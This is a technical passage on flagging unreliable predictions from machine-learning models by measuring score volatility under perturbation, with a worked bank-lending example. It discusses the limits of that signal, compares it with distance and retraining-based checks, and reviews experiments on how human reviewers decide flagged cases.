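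The rest of the protocol also applies here. The analyst compares the answers that change under paraphrasing with the same number of answers in which the model had the least confidence, then checks whether, among answers with similar confidence, those that change are wrong more often. Asking the same question again is also a worthwhile test, because if the answers that change on repetition reveal the same errors, nobody needs to write paraphrases.

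### Why results vary between kinds of data

Part of the explanation is which changes the model was trained to ignore. Chapagai and colleagues flipped images horizontally during training, which taught their classifiers to give an X-ray and its mirror image the same prediction. They then measured volatility with that same flip. A classifier trained this way may well give both images the same prediction even when it is wrong, which would weaken volatility as a signal of error. The results of Wei and colleagues fit this explanation, since corruptions exposed more failures than geometric and brightness changes did. However, they warn that their two sets of perturbations also differed in strength, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. It would be sensible to test a model with at least one perturbation that its developers did not use in training.

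Whether volatility helps predict errors also depends on the model's form. In the logistic regression example, volatility depended only on the score, so it could add no information beyond the score. It could add information in more flexible models, but their local differences may not track errors.

Outcome noise also limits how well any signal can predict errors, and lending has more of it than X-ray reading, where a radiologist can often see the right answer. Suppose a bank approves equal numbers of people with a 5% and a 15% chance of default, and knows each person's exact chance. Ranking approvals by those chances gives an error AUC of only 0.64, because most people in the riskier group repay and some in the safer group default. An error AUC of 0.60 would therefore be close to the best this bank could achieve, though it would be disappointing on an image task with clear answers.

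Faulty labels have a similar effect. A computer program extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' written reports, while panels of radiologists labelled the Stanford and Hanoi images. Chapagai and colleagues think some of the NIH false alarms were probably real findings that the labels had missed. Any signal that correctly treated those cases as safe would score lower as a result.

### When the population changes

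A test measures how volatility relates to errors only in the cases it includes, and that relationship may change later. Suppose a bank's test included 2,000 volatile applicants with an error rate of 15% and 8,000 steady ones with an error rate of 4%. Flagging the volatile applicants would catch 300 of the 620 errors, or 48%. Then a recession begins, and people with secure-looking files start to default. The error rate rises to 17% among volatile applicants and 10% among steady ones. With the same number of applicants in each group, the rule now catches 340 of 1,140 errors, or 30%. The model hasn't changed, so if similar people apply, their volatility readings will look the same as before.

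The hospital study shows that a cutoff can fail on a new population. For edema, which is fluid in the lungs, one classifier detected 42% of cases at the NIH but under 1% at Stanford with the same cutoff. It still ranked the Stanford patients well, with an AUC above 0.82. A wrong cutoff also distorts the margin, since a patient who should be borderline may appear safely on one side. The flip rate has the same weakness because it counts crossings of the same cutoff. Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting cutoffs on a local sample before use, and it makes sense to do this before testing either signal.

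A rule that combines several signals can also fail when one of them relates to errors differently at a new site. At the NIH, Chapagai and colleagues fitted a logistic model to the margin, mirror-image disagreement and a measure of how far the saliency map concentrated on the chest. For one of their classifiers, more concentrated maps went with slightly more errors, so the measure received a small negative weight of −0.071. In Hanoi, more concentrated maps went with fewer errors, so including the measure lowered the combined rule's error AUC by 0.023. When they refitted the rule on Hanoi data, the weight became +0.348, but the measure still gave no clear improvement.

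Much of this reversal probably came from the mix of cases. In Hanoi, the saliency measure had an error AUC of 0.618 across all positive findings, but the median within a single type of finding was 0.53, barely better than chance. The pooled figure was higher partly because some types of finding had both more concentrated maps and fewer false alarms. Volatility could mislead a bank in the same way. If self-employed applicants have more volatile scores and also default more often, volatility will appear to predict errors even if it doesn't help predict which self-employed applicants will default. Its apparent value would then vary with the share of self-employed applicants. Repeating the test within each large group of applicants would expose this.

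Large changes in conditions can make the signal nearly useless for predicting errors. Under the most extreme print conditions that Wei and colleagues tested, average classifier accuracy was below 20%, and the error AUC of their best signal fell to 0.512, close to chance. When most predictions are wrong, ranking individual images helps little, and the sensible response is to stop relying on the classifier in those conditions.

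For these reasons, the bank should test the rule on loans made later than those it used to set it up, rather than on a random split of old loans. It could choose the radius and the number of reviews using loans from 2023, then keep both fixed and plot the curves for loans from 2024. It should repeat the test as new outcomes arrive. The evidence will still lag, because the applicants in the latest test will have applied under the conditions of a year or more ago.

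## Errors that volatility misses and signals that can catch them

Suppose the bank's model gives every applicant a score of 0.14, the average default rate among past borrowers. Every perturbed copy of every file also scores 0.14, so each applicant's rPPV and flip rate are zero. With a cutoff of 0.20, the bank approves everyone and gets 14% of its decisions wrong. Volatility can't help the bank find those errors, because it is the same for every applicant.

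No bank would use this model, but a more realistic model can behave in much the same way for some applicants. It gives those applicants stable but wrong scores, so a rule that flags the most volatile cases never sends them to a reviewer.

### Missed patterns, wrong labels and missing variables

A smooth model can miss a pattern that its shape can't fit. Suppose 30% of applicants under 25 and 30% of those over 65 default, compared with 10% of everyone in between, and each of the outer groups makes up a tenth of the total. A logistic model that uses only age can't predict higher risk at both ends, because its predictions can only rise with age or fall with age. If ages are spread symmetrically around the middle, the best fit predicts a 14% risk at every age. The bank then approves a 23-year-old at an expected loss of $1,500, when refusing her would cost $875. Adding noise to her recorded age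 wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the prediction would stay the same.

The analyst could detect this error by finding past borrowers who resemble the applicant and comparing their outcomes with the model's predictions. Among 200 borrowers under 25, the model predicts 28 defaults, but about 60 occurred. Staudinger, Schuetz and Schrefl (2021) recommend a version of this check in *A Reference Process for Judging Reliability of Classification Results in Predictive Analytics*. They measure the model's accuracy on the training cases nearest to the new one, and advise mistrusting a prediction if, for example, local accuracy is 60% and overall accuracy is 85%.

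This signal needs a lot of labelled data. If the model got 10 of an applicant's 50 nearest neighbours wrong, the local error rate is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 33%. Using more neighbours narrows the interval but brings in people less like the applicant. As with any count of errors, the neighbours should come from held-out data where possible.

Neighbours don't help if their labels are wrong in the same way. Suppose the bank's old system recorded a self-employed borrower as defaulting after one missed payment, but a salaried borrower only after three. The recorded default rate for the self-employed is 24%, while the rate under the three-payment rule is 14%. A model trained on these records gives self-employed applicants scores of about 0.24 and refuses them. Their scores are steady, and the neighbour check finds a perfect match between the predicted 24% and the recorded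 24%. The loss estimates in *Locus* would go wrong too, since they are also fitted to recorded outcomes. (Random labelling mistakes are different, because a flexible model may turn them into bumps that volatility can detect.)

To find a consistent labelling error, somebody has to relabel some cases. If staff applied the three-payment rule to 200 self-employed borrowers' files, they would expect to find about 28 defaults instead of the recorded 48. At 15 minutes a file, this would take 50 hours.

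Errors caused by a missing variable are even harder to detect. Suppose the bank doesn't know what its applicants owe to other lenders. Among applicants who score 0.14, one in five has large outside debts and a 38% chance of default, while the rest have an 8% chance. The average is 14%, so the score is right for the group and the neighbour check shows no error. The bank can't perturb a field that isn't in the file, so its only remedy is to obtain the information, perhaps for a sample of applicants first. Refusing those with large outside debts would save $1,125 each, or $225 per applicant checked, so a credit report that revealed the debts would be worth buying for anything less than $225.

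### Saturation on novel inputs

A score can also be steady because it is close to zero or one. Suppose a logistic model calculates an applicant's log-odds of default as −2 plus 0.04 for each percentage point of debt-to-income ratio. The training data contain ratios from 0% to 60%. A retired applicant who lives on her savings has a small income and a ratio of 250%, so her log-odds are 8 and her score is 0.99966.

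Noise of 5 percentage points in her ratio gives noise of 0.2 in the log-odds. A fall of 0.2 in the log-odds lowers her score by less than 0.0001, to 0.99959. Her rPPV is about 0.00007, compared with 0.051 for Ben, and the cutoff is 47 standard deviations away, so her flip rate is effectively zero. But no training case had a ratio anywhere near hers. The model has extended a slope it learned from ordinary borrowers, and neither a low rPPV nor a large margin is evidence that the slope continues that far. Measuring volatility in log-odds doesn't solve the problem, because the result would be 0.2 for every applicant with the same noise.

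Many neural networks behave similarly. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a three-step proof for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged.

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, the raw score for each class is a linear function of the inputs.
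2. If an analyst multiplies all the inputs by a larger and larger factor, the case eventually enters a region that it never leaves. It can't keep changing regions, because there are finitely many and a straight line can't leave one of them and come back.
3. In that last region, each class's raw score changes at a constant rate as the factor grows. Unless two classes tie for the fastest rate, one pulls steadily ahead of the others, and its probability approaches one.

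The result holds for almost every starting point unless two classes have identical weights in some region, which would be very unusual in a trained network. Hein and colleagues also tested it by scaling up images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

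They then trained networks to give low-confidence predictions on noise. On unscaled noise images, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest possible with ten classes, and its error rate on real photographs did not increase. But scaling up the noise images still raised the network's confidence to 99.9%, at a median factor of 45, as the theorem implies.

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) later connected this result to volatility by proving that as a single input becomes extreme, the slope of a ReLU network's predicted probabilities generally approaches zero, so small perturbations have almost no effect. The exception is when a decision boundary runs parallel to the direction in which the input changes, because the case then never moves away from the boundary. Inputs need not be absurd for the slope to flatten. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling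 Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026), which builds on the theorem, reports that its model's predictions had already settled into their long-run pattern a few years beyond the time points supplied.

Other researchers changed the networks. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) replaces the fixed weights in the last layer with a bell curve of possible weights, so that far from the training data, confidence stays below a limit less than one. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, found that such networks could still be too confident, and added a component that makes them as uncertain as possible far from the data. These changes help a bank that flags low-confidence cases, but not necessarily one that flags volatile cases, because a score that has settled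 at 0.5 is as steady as one that has settled at 1.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) provide the most important qualification in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. Across eight image and text datasets, networks usually became less confident as inputs became more unusual. Their predictions moved towards the constant output that would do best if the network had to ignore its input. In classification, that output is the share of each class in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals inside the network, so its fixed internal constants had more influence on the output.

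The two findings are compatible. Hein and colleagues let inputs grow without limit, and note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. Kang and colleagues mostly tested unusual images within that range, such as sketches and corrupted photographs. A bank has to consider both cases, and volatility may be low in either. If a strange application pushes the network's output towards its constant, the score will be near 0.14 and the bank will approve the loan, as it would with the model that gives everyone the same score.

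Methods designed to measure uncertainty haven't reliably detected unfamiliar inputs. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) compared six of them on three artificial datasets. All six gave reasonably accurate probabilities on ordinary test cases, but none of the four based on neural networks consistently became more uncertain on novel inputs. *Trust Issues* (2020) tested uncertainty methods on hospital records, which are closer to a bank's data. None of the methods it applied to neural networks that predict deaths in intensive care reliably detected unfamiliar patients.

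### Distance from the training data

The direct way to detect a novel input is to measure its distance from the training cases. If debt-to-income ratios have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the retired applicant is almost 13 standard deviations from the nearest training case. To set a threshold, the analyst can calculate the distance from each of a few thousand ordinary held-out cases to its nearest training case, then flag new applicants whose distance exceeds 99% of those distances. This would add about 100 reviews for every 10,000 ordinary applicants, plus reviews of any unusual ones.

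Some models' outputs depend directly on how far a case is from the training data. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose output is a sum of bumps centred on the training cases. Far from all of those cases, the bumps shrink towards zero, so every class gets nearly the same probability. Volatility would be close to zero there too, but a check for low confidence would catch the case.

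Measuring how far a case is from the training data requires access to that data. A bank that buys its model could compare the case with its own past applicants instead, but this would only show whether the case is new to the bank, which doesn't establish whether it is new to the model.

Distance also becomes less informative as the number of inputs grows. Suppose each applicant's file has 100 unrelated inputs, each with a standard deviation of one. Two ordinary applicants are typically about 14.1 units apart. A third applicant with one input five standard deviations from its mean, and otherwise ordinary inputs, is typically only about 15.0 units from either of them. Checking the range of each input separately would catch the third applicant, but would miss someone with an unusual combination of ordinary values.

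A model can also be right about a novel case. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cites a proof that ReLU networks can extend a linear relationship correctly beyond their training data if that data is varied enough. If risk keeps rising with the debt ratio, the retired applicant's score may be right, and a reviewer will spend time confirming it.

### When unrealistic copies make a sound prediction look volatile

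Volatility can also produce false alarms. Suppose each file lists an applicant's separate debts and their total, and the log-odds happen to include the term

0.5 × (total debt − sum of separate debts),

measured in thousands of dollars. The term is zero for every real applicant, so it has never affected a decision, and the training data gave the fitting program no reason to remove it. An analyst who adds $1,000 noise to the total alone will change the log-odds by 0.5 in a typical copy. For an applicant who scores 0.14, the rPPV is about 0.065, which is higher than Ben's. If the analyst recalculates the total for each copy, this volatility disappears.

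Staudinger and colleagues try to prevent false alarms by discarding impossible values and giving each type of perturbation a colour. Red means the prediction should stay the same, for example when a sensor reading changes by less than the sensor's known error. Orange means a change in the prediction needs a closer look, and green means a change is expected and isn't a sign of unreliability.

Their example shows how much judgement this still requires. They trained a logistic model on records of a Portuguese bank's telephone campaign to predict which customers would open a long-term deposit. When the model predicted "no" for one customer, the analysts made 125 copies of his file, covering every combination of three marital statuses, two answers to whether he had credit in default, and balances up to 10% higher or lower. The prediction changed to "yes" in 41 copies, a flip rate of 33%. Yet the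 model was 93% accurate on the 1,500 training cases nearest to him, compared with 78% overall, so the neighbour check gave little reason for doubt.

In all the flipped copies that Staudinger and colleagues print, the customer's default status changes from "no" to "yes". They call this a small change that could be true, because the customer might have defaulted at another bank. But half of the possible combinations include this change, which makes it look far more common than it probably is. If all 41 flips came from that half, and 2% of similar customers had a hidden default, weighting each copy by its plausibility would lower the flip rate from 33% to about 1.3%. The 33% mostly reflects how the analysts built the list.

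### Why volatility should not become a target

Lowering a model's volatility can make its decisions worse. If a bank told its vendor to halve the model's average volatility, the vendor could quickly do so by moving every score halfway towards 0.14, which would halve every change in a score. Suppose the original scores were the true probabilities of default. An applicant with a 24% chance of default would now score 0.19, so the bank would approve her at an expected loss of $1,200, when refusing her would cost $950.

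The AUC, the usual accuracy measure for credit models, would not reveal the damage. It depends only on the order of the scores, and moving them all halfway towards the same number leaves the order unchanged. To find the damage, the bank would have to compare the scores with actual default rates or calculate its losses at the cutoff.

Smoothing helps when it removes a false pattern, such as the ridge near Ben's income, but it would also flatten a real jump. The least volatile model in the Taiwan credit study was also the least accurate. A bank should therefore choose between models by their losses on held-out cases, and accept a smoother model only if those losses don't rise.

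### Disagreement among retrained models

Retraining a model can reveal predictions that depend on chance, including some that are steady in the installed model. Miller and Blume report the most detailed results in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, where they propose two measures of this instability. They train the same kind of model 100 times to get 100 risk estimates for each patient.

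The empirical prediction interval width (ePIW) is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a patient's estimates. If the middle 95% of the estimates lie between 0.20 and 0.46, the width is 0.26.

The empirical decision flip rate (eDFR) is the share of pairs of models that make different decisions about the patient. If 73 of 100 models recommend treatment and 27 don't, 73 × 27 = 1,971 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, and the rate is 0.40. With 100 models, the rate can't exceed about 0.51, which it reaches when the models split evenly, although Miller and Blume give its range as 0 to 1. The flip rate for perturbed copies is on a different scale because it is the share of copies whose decision differs from the original, which can reach 100%.

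They first tested the measures on simulated data, where they knew each person's true risk. Only three of the five inputs affected the outcome, and the decision threshold was about 0.53. Each model trained on either 500 or 5,000 cases and made predictions for the same 10,000 people. In one version of the experiment, every training run used a new sample of data, while in the other only the random seed changed.

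The models were about equally accurate overall. Average accuracy ranged from 72.4% to 73.8% with new samples of 500 cases, and was 74.0% or 74.1% for every model with samples of 5,000. Individual predictions varied much more. The next table gives interval widths for people whose true risk was between 0.4 and 0.5. The "random-batch" model is an ordinary logistic regression fitted using small random batches of data, as the neural networks were.

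| Model (number of parameters) | New data, 500 cases | New seed, 500 cases | New data, 5,000 cases | New seed, 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (6) | 0.260 | 0 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Logistic, random-batch (6) | 0.240 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.105 |
| Logistic with polynomial terms (21) | 0.407 | 0 | 0.130 | 0 |
| Network, one hidden layer (281) | 0.389 | 0.107 | 0.128 | 0.069 |
| Network, two hidden layers (33,841) | 0.491 | 0.137 | 0.154 | 0.093 |

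The decision flip rates for the same people were as follows.

| Model | New data, 500 cases | New seed, 500 cases | New data, 5,000 cases | New seed, 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.304 | 0 | 0.104 | 0 |
| Logistic, random-batch | 0.275 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.101 |
| Logistic with polynomial terms | 0.390 | 0 | 0.168 | 0 |
| Network, one hidden layer | 0.369 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.050 |
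| Network, two hidden layers | 0.398 | 0.062 | 0.155 | 0.069 |

With 500 cases, the larger network's estimates for someone whose true risk was 0.45 typically spanned 49 percentage points. At least one end of that range must be 24 points or more from the true risk, so some of the models were badly wrong about that person even though their overall accuracy was normal. As with volatility, the disagreement doesn't show which models were wrong.

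Miller and Blume conclude that seeds alone can cause about as much instability in flexible models as new training data does. This seems too strong for the small samples, where the larger network's width was 0.137 from seeds alone and 0.491 from new data, a ratio of 28%. With 5,000 cases the ratio was 60%. Seeds can also make simple models unstable. The random-batch logistic model had only six parameters, but with 5,000 cases its width was 0.105 from seeds alone and 0.114 from new data. A bank with such a model might remove most of the instability by changing the fitting method.

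A wide interval doesn't always put the decision in doubt. For people with a true risk below 0.1, the larger network's interval width was 0.205 with new samples of 500 cases, but its decision flip rate rounded to zero because the estimates rarely came near the 0.53 decision threshold.

Miller and Blume found the same thing with real patients when they used data from GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart attack treatments, to predict death within 30 days. About 7% of patients died, and the decision threshold was also about 7%. Estimates from a neural network with 34,381 parameters varied much more than those from a logistic model with nine, whether the data or only the random seed changed. But the network's estimates varied most for high-risk patients, who were usually well above the threshold, so many of the changes would not have altered their treatment. These changes might still matter to a doctor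 who wants to know whether a patient's risk is 20% or 40%.

The two GUSTO-I models had similar accuracy and log-loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes. The similar accuracy is weak evidence that they were equally good, since a model that predicted survival for everyone would be right about 93% of the time. Miller and Blume also didn't test whether unstable estimates were more often followed by wrong decisions about real patients. A bank that wants to use retraining instability to flag cases would have to run that test itself and compare how well instability and the margin predict wrong decisions.

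Retraining requires more resources than measuring volatility. The bank needs the training data and the full training procedure, and must keep several models running to score each new applicant.

Retrained models can also agree on the wrong answer. If the bank retrained the constant model from the start of this section on new samples of 500 borrowers, its interval width would be only about 0.06, so it would look far more reliable than any model in the new-data column. Models that share wrong labels or lack the same variable also tend to make the same mistakes. Miller and Blume acknowledge that their measures don't account for label noise, unmeasured causes or changes in the population.

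Volatility is particularly unreliable for novel inputs. Ulmer and Cinà extended their proof to groups of networks and showed that several standard measures of disagreement also settle at fixed values as an input becomes extreme. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) describes cases where models that predict forces between atoms disagreed less as they moved further beyond their training data. Agreement among retrained models is therefore a poor substitute for measuring an input's distance from the training data.

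### Risk Advisor and the sources of failure

Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum made an early attempt to separate these problems for a black-box model in *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (2021). Their system, Risk Advisor, trains a second model to predict where the black-box model makes mistakes. It needs the training cases, their true labels and the black-box model's predictions, but not access to that model's internals.

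The second model is a group of ten boosted-tree models, each of which estimates the probability that the first model's prediction is wrong. Risk Advisor derives three scores from these estimates.

- The average estimated probability of error indicates a limitation of the first model, such as a pattern it can't represent.
- The average entropy of the ten estimates indicates noise. Entropy measures how undecided an estimate is, from 0 when the probability is 0 or 1 to a maximum of 1 when it is 0.5.
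- The entropy of the average estimate, minus the average entropy, indicates novelty. It is high when the ten models disagree.

If all ten estimate a 50% chance of error for one applicant, the entropy of the average and the average entropy are both 1, so the noise score is 1 and the novelty score is 0. For another applicant, five estimate 10% and five estimate 90%. The average is still 50%, but each estimate has an entropy of only 0.47, so the noise score is 0.47 and the novelty score is 0.53. Both applicants have the same overall risk score, which is the sum of the three scores. More training data might help with the second applicant but probably not the first.

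Lahoti and colleagues tested each score on artificial data with a known problem. In one test, the two classes formed concentric circles, and the first model was a logistic regression, which can only draw a straight line between them. Risk Advisor's error score identified the areas that the line misclassified, without any information about the type of model.

On real data, the overall risk score was usually at least as good at identifying errors as the first model's confidence. For a logistic model that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam, the error AUC was 0.70 with confidence and 0.83 with the risk score. For a neural network that predicted income from census records, it was 0.80 with either, and for a random forest that predicted heart disease, it was 0.75 with confidence and 0.72 with the risk score.

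The novelty score was less consistent. For models trained on white wine, it separated red wines from white with an AUC between 0.81 and 0.91. For models trained on men's census records, it separated women from men with an AUC between 0.48 and 0.57, which is close to chance, although Lahoti and colleagues write that the AUC was always above 0.5. This may be partly because men and women with similar recorded characteristics are hard to tell apart. The researchers could not check on real data whether the system had identified the right cause of each error, because nobody knew the true causes.

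The novelty score did help choose which new cases to label. Lahoti and colleagues started with a logistic model for heart disease that was about 60% accurate on patients from unfamiliar hospitals, then added labelled cases with the highest novelty scores and retrained it. Adding 20% of the available cases raised accuracy on those patients to about 90%, while other ways of choosing cases left it at around 70% even after 40% had been added.

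## What human review of flagged cases achieves, and who is flagged

Suppose the bank's model decides 10,000 applications and gets 500 of them wrong. The bank flags 1,000 applications, including 200 of the errors. Perfect reviewers would reduce the number of errors to 300. But suppose the reviewers correct only 80% of the 200 wrong decisions, which removes 160 errors, and wrongly overturn 5% of the 800 right ones, which adds 40. That leaves 500 − 160 + 40 = 380 errors, so review removes 120 errors instead of 200.

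Comparing accuracy on the flagged cases gives the same result. The model decided 800 of them correctly and the reviewers decide 920 correctly, a difference of 120. The gain from review therefore depends on how accurate people are on the flagged cases, which their accuracy on ordinary applications may not predict well.

In general, if the bank flags *n* cases and a share *e* of those decisions are wrong, and if reviewers correct a share *c* of the wrong decisions and overturn a share *w* of the right ones, then

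errors removed = *n* × [*e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *w*].

The table changes one number at a time by ten percentage points.

| Change to the example | Errors left |
|---|---|
| No change | 380 |
| Reviewers correct 90% of wrong decisions instead of 80% | 360 |
| Reviewers overturn 15% of right decisions instead of 5% | 460 |
| 30% of flagged decisions are wrong instead of 20% | 295 |

The share of flagged decisions that are wrong matters most, closely followed by the rate at which reviewers overturn right decisions. The rate at which they correct wrong decisions matters much less. Right decisions outnumber wrong ones four to one in this queue, so even a low rate of wrongful overturning adds many errors. If reviewers overturned 20% of the right decisions, they would add as many errors as they removed.

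Review reduces errors only if *e* exceeds *w*/(*c* + *w*), which is 5.9% for these reviewers. Only 5% of all the model's decisions are wrong. If the signal were no better than picking the bank's 1,000 cases at random, even these good reviewers would correct 40 errors and add about 48, leaving slightly more errors than if there were no review.

Measuring *w* is difficult because the bank doesn't see outcomes for applicants reviewers refuse. One solution is to mix old files with known outcomes into the queue without telling reviewers which ones they are.

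### Experiments on people who decide flagged cases

The arithmetic treats *c* and *w* as fixed, but they can depend on what the reviewer sees. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Their system handed an image to a person when the model's score fell in a range where people had been more accurate than the model. They recruited 198 people online, showed each person 80 of these deferred images, and asked whether an animal was present. Each image came with the model's prediction, a message that the model had deferred, both, or neither.

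| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither message | 58.4% |
| Only that the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| Only the model's prediction | about 56% |
| Both messages | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from the published averages.) The deferral message improved accuracy, possibly because it led people to expect a hard image and concentrate. Showing the model's prediction reduced accuracy. When participants saw a wrong prediction without the deferral message, they agreed with it 58% of the time.

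On average, showing the prediction raised agreement with the model by 8 percentage points. The increase was 11.6 points when people were unsure of their own judgement and 4.5 when they were confident. Showing the prediction did more harm than good because people already often agreed with the model when it was right, so a correct prediction could change fewer answers. Compared with seeing neither message, seeing the prediction alone raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points on images the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on images it had misclassified.

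The overall harm depends on how often the model is wrong. Bondi and colleagues chose the images so that the model was wrong about exactly half of them. The bank's model is wrong about only 20% of the cases in its queue, where the same two effects would raise reviewers' accuracy by about 2 points. The experiment therefore can't settle whether to show reviewers the prediction in a queue with fewer errors. The 2-point estimate doesn't settle it for the bank either, since loan officers may react differently.

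Review can also add more errors than it corrects. Without seeing the model's prediction, participants were right about 66.3% of the images that the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Reviewers with those rates would correct 101 of the bank's 200 flagged errors but add about 270, raising total errors from 500 to about 670. They would avoid adding errors overall only if at least 40% of the flagged decisions were wrong. The volunteers whose labels the researchers used to design the system had been right about 96% of images overall, so it is risky to judge reviewers by their record on ordinary cases.

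Participants in the experiment didn't know that every image had been deferred, so the message made some images stand out. In a bank's review queue every case is flagged, and the effect on attention may wear off. The message also gave no reason for the deferral, so the experiment doesn't show whether explaining a flag helps.

Medical evidence is more encouraging, though it comes from old records. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that chooses between a diagnostic model and clinicians. It uses past cases, each with the model's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis, to estimate whether the model or the clinicians are more likely to be right at each score. It can therefore leave a low-confidence case with the model if clinicians do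 no better on such cases.

The researchers tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where at least two readers normally examine each one. CoDoC found slightly more cancers than that procedure (68.3% against 67.6%) and reduced false alarms among women without cancer from 3.9% to 3.1%, a fall of about a fifth, although the abstract gives 25%. It also reduced clinicians' reading workload by 66%.

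CoDoC worked because clinicians and the model often made different mistakes. Another version, which deferred to a single reader, found 72.6% of cancers, compared with 62.7% for the reader alone and 64.9% for the model alone, with a broadly similar rate of false alarms. In the wildlife experiment, however, people and the model tended to fail on the same images. Dvijotham and colleagues found that no rule for deferring cases could have brought a significant improvement for two of the five commercial tuberculosis systems they tested.

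However, the clinicians had made their decisions years earlier during normal screening, not while reviewing a queue of cases that a model had left undecided. The study therefore assumes that people would make the same decisions when reviewing such a queue, and the wildlife experiment calls that assumption into question. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings as hypothetical.

The mix of cases in the queue can also affect people's judgement. In *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), 226 people each classified 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. A trained deferral rule had handed over all the images. Some participants saw equal numbers of each type, while others saw 90% of one type and did worse on that type. People who saw mostly smooth galaxies classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% in the balanced group and 79% among people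 who saw few smooth ones. The researchers suspect that people expect answers to vary and begin to doubt a long run of identical ones. Participants in the unbalanced groups were more likely to be wrong when they switched answers after a long run, but the researchers call this evidence inconclusive.

If the same thing happens with loans, it would increase *w*, the rate of wrongful overturning. A reviewer who has agreed with the model on 15 files in a row may feel that the model must be wrong on the next one. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the queue may be unbalanced. A bank could tell reviewers roughly what share of flagged decisions turned out to be wrong in past checks.

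None of these studies used volatility to select cases for review. The wildlife and medical systems used the model's score, and the galaxy system used a rule trained to defer cases to people. The studies show how people can behave when reviewing referred cases, but *c* and *w* could be better or worse for volatile cases. A bank can measure both values by giving different reviewers different versions of the screen and comparing their decisions on old files with known outcomes.

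### What to show the reviewer

A volatility check could help a reviewer by identifying the input whose change alters the decision. For Ben, the screen could show that his score is 0.14 at his recorded income of $50,000 but would be 0.23 at an income between $49,000 and $49,800. It could also show that his file contains only one payslip, so the reviewer would know to check his income.

That information alone could lead to a worse decision. Suppose a second payslip puts Ben's income at $49,500. A reviewer who trusts the model would now refuse him. But if the ridge is an artefact of overfitting, his real chance of default is still 14% and the bank should approve him. The reviewer also needs to know how much evidence supports the jump. If the training data include only 20 borrowers in that income band, five of whom defaulted, the screen should show those numbers.

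The range of scores, here 0.14 to 0.23 with about a third of the copies above the cutoff, is also useful. It should come with a warning that it shows how much the model's output varies under small changes to the file, and is not an interval that probably contains Ben's true chance of default.

Standard explanations can mislead here. LIME, a common method for explaining single predictions, scores altered copies of a case, fits a straight-line formula to the results, and uses the formula's weights as the explanation. For Ben, the copies with lower incomes land on the ridge, so the explanation is that more income reduces his risk. An applicant who earns $48,800, just below the ridge, gets the opposite explanation, that more income increases the risk, because the copies with higher incomes land on the ridge.

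Breeden (2025), in *How Understanding Forecast Uncertainty Resolves the Explainability Problem in Machine Learning Models*, treats such instability as a sign of limited local predictability. He advises lenders to check whether a prediction is usable before trying to explain it. This seems right for review screens, since a tidy list of reasons for Ben's score would make the score look more reliable than it is.

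The evidence for the general claim is weaker. Breeden tested it on four artificial functions and found correlations above 0.99 between the spread of the perturbed scores and a measure of the local slope, which he uses to measure how unstable explanations are. But his own derivation shows that the spread is roughly proportional to the slope when the noise is small, so a close match is almost guaranteed. The tests used no real outcomes, so they don't show whether unstable predictions are wrong more often. A steep slope also doesn't make an explanation unstable. Carla's score falls by 0.01 for every extra $1,000 of income throughout her neighbourhood, and that explanation would be just as stable if the slope were steeper.

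A second measure in the paper, the typical distance between the perturbed scores and the best straight line through them, is more helpful for a reviewer. With $500 noise, this distance is about 0.03 for Ben and zero for Carla. When it is small, a simple explanation describes the model's behaviour near the case, but when it is large, the reviewer should see the scores themselves, perhaps as a small graph.

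Breeden recommends using a simpler fallback model, such as logistic regression, when a prediction is unusable, and doesn't propose human review. A bank should test the fallback model alongside human review, because it costs little and takes no time. If the fallback model gets 12% of the flagged cases wrong and reviewers get 8% wrong, review prevents 40 more errors per 1,000 flagged cases, and the bank can decide whether that justifies the staff.

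Evidence that the model lacked may help a reviewer more than anything already on the screen. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the person who takes over an uncertain credit case has no better access to the outcome than the model. A reviewer with the same file as the model can apply common sense to it, but a second payslip, a call to the employer or a list of debts to other lenders provides new information.

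It is less clear whether the reviewer should see the model's decision. Sargeant and colleagues compare withholding uncertain predictions with showing them alongside a yellow warning flag. They argue that showing them is legally safer in the UK, partly because every applicant then goes through the same kind of process, but they are unsure whether it leads to better decisions. The wildlife experiment supports withholding them, at least when the model is often wrong. As a possible compromise, the reviewer could examine the file and the new evidence and record a provisional decision before seeing the model's. None of the experiments above tested this order.

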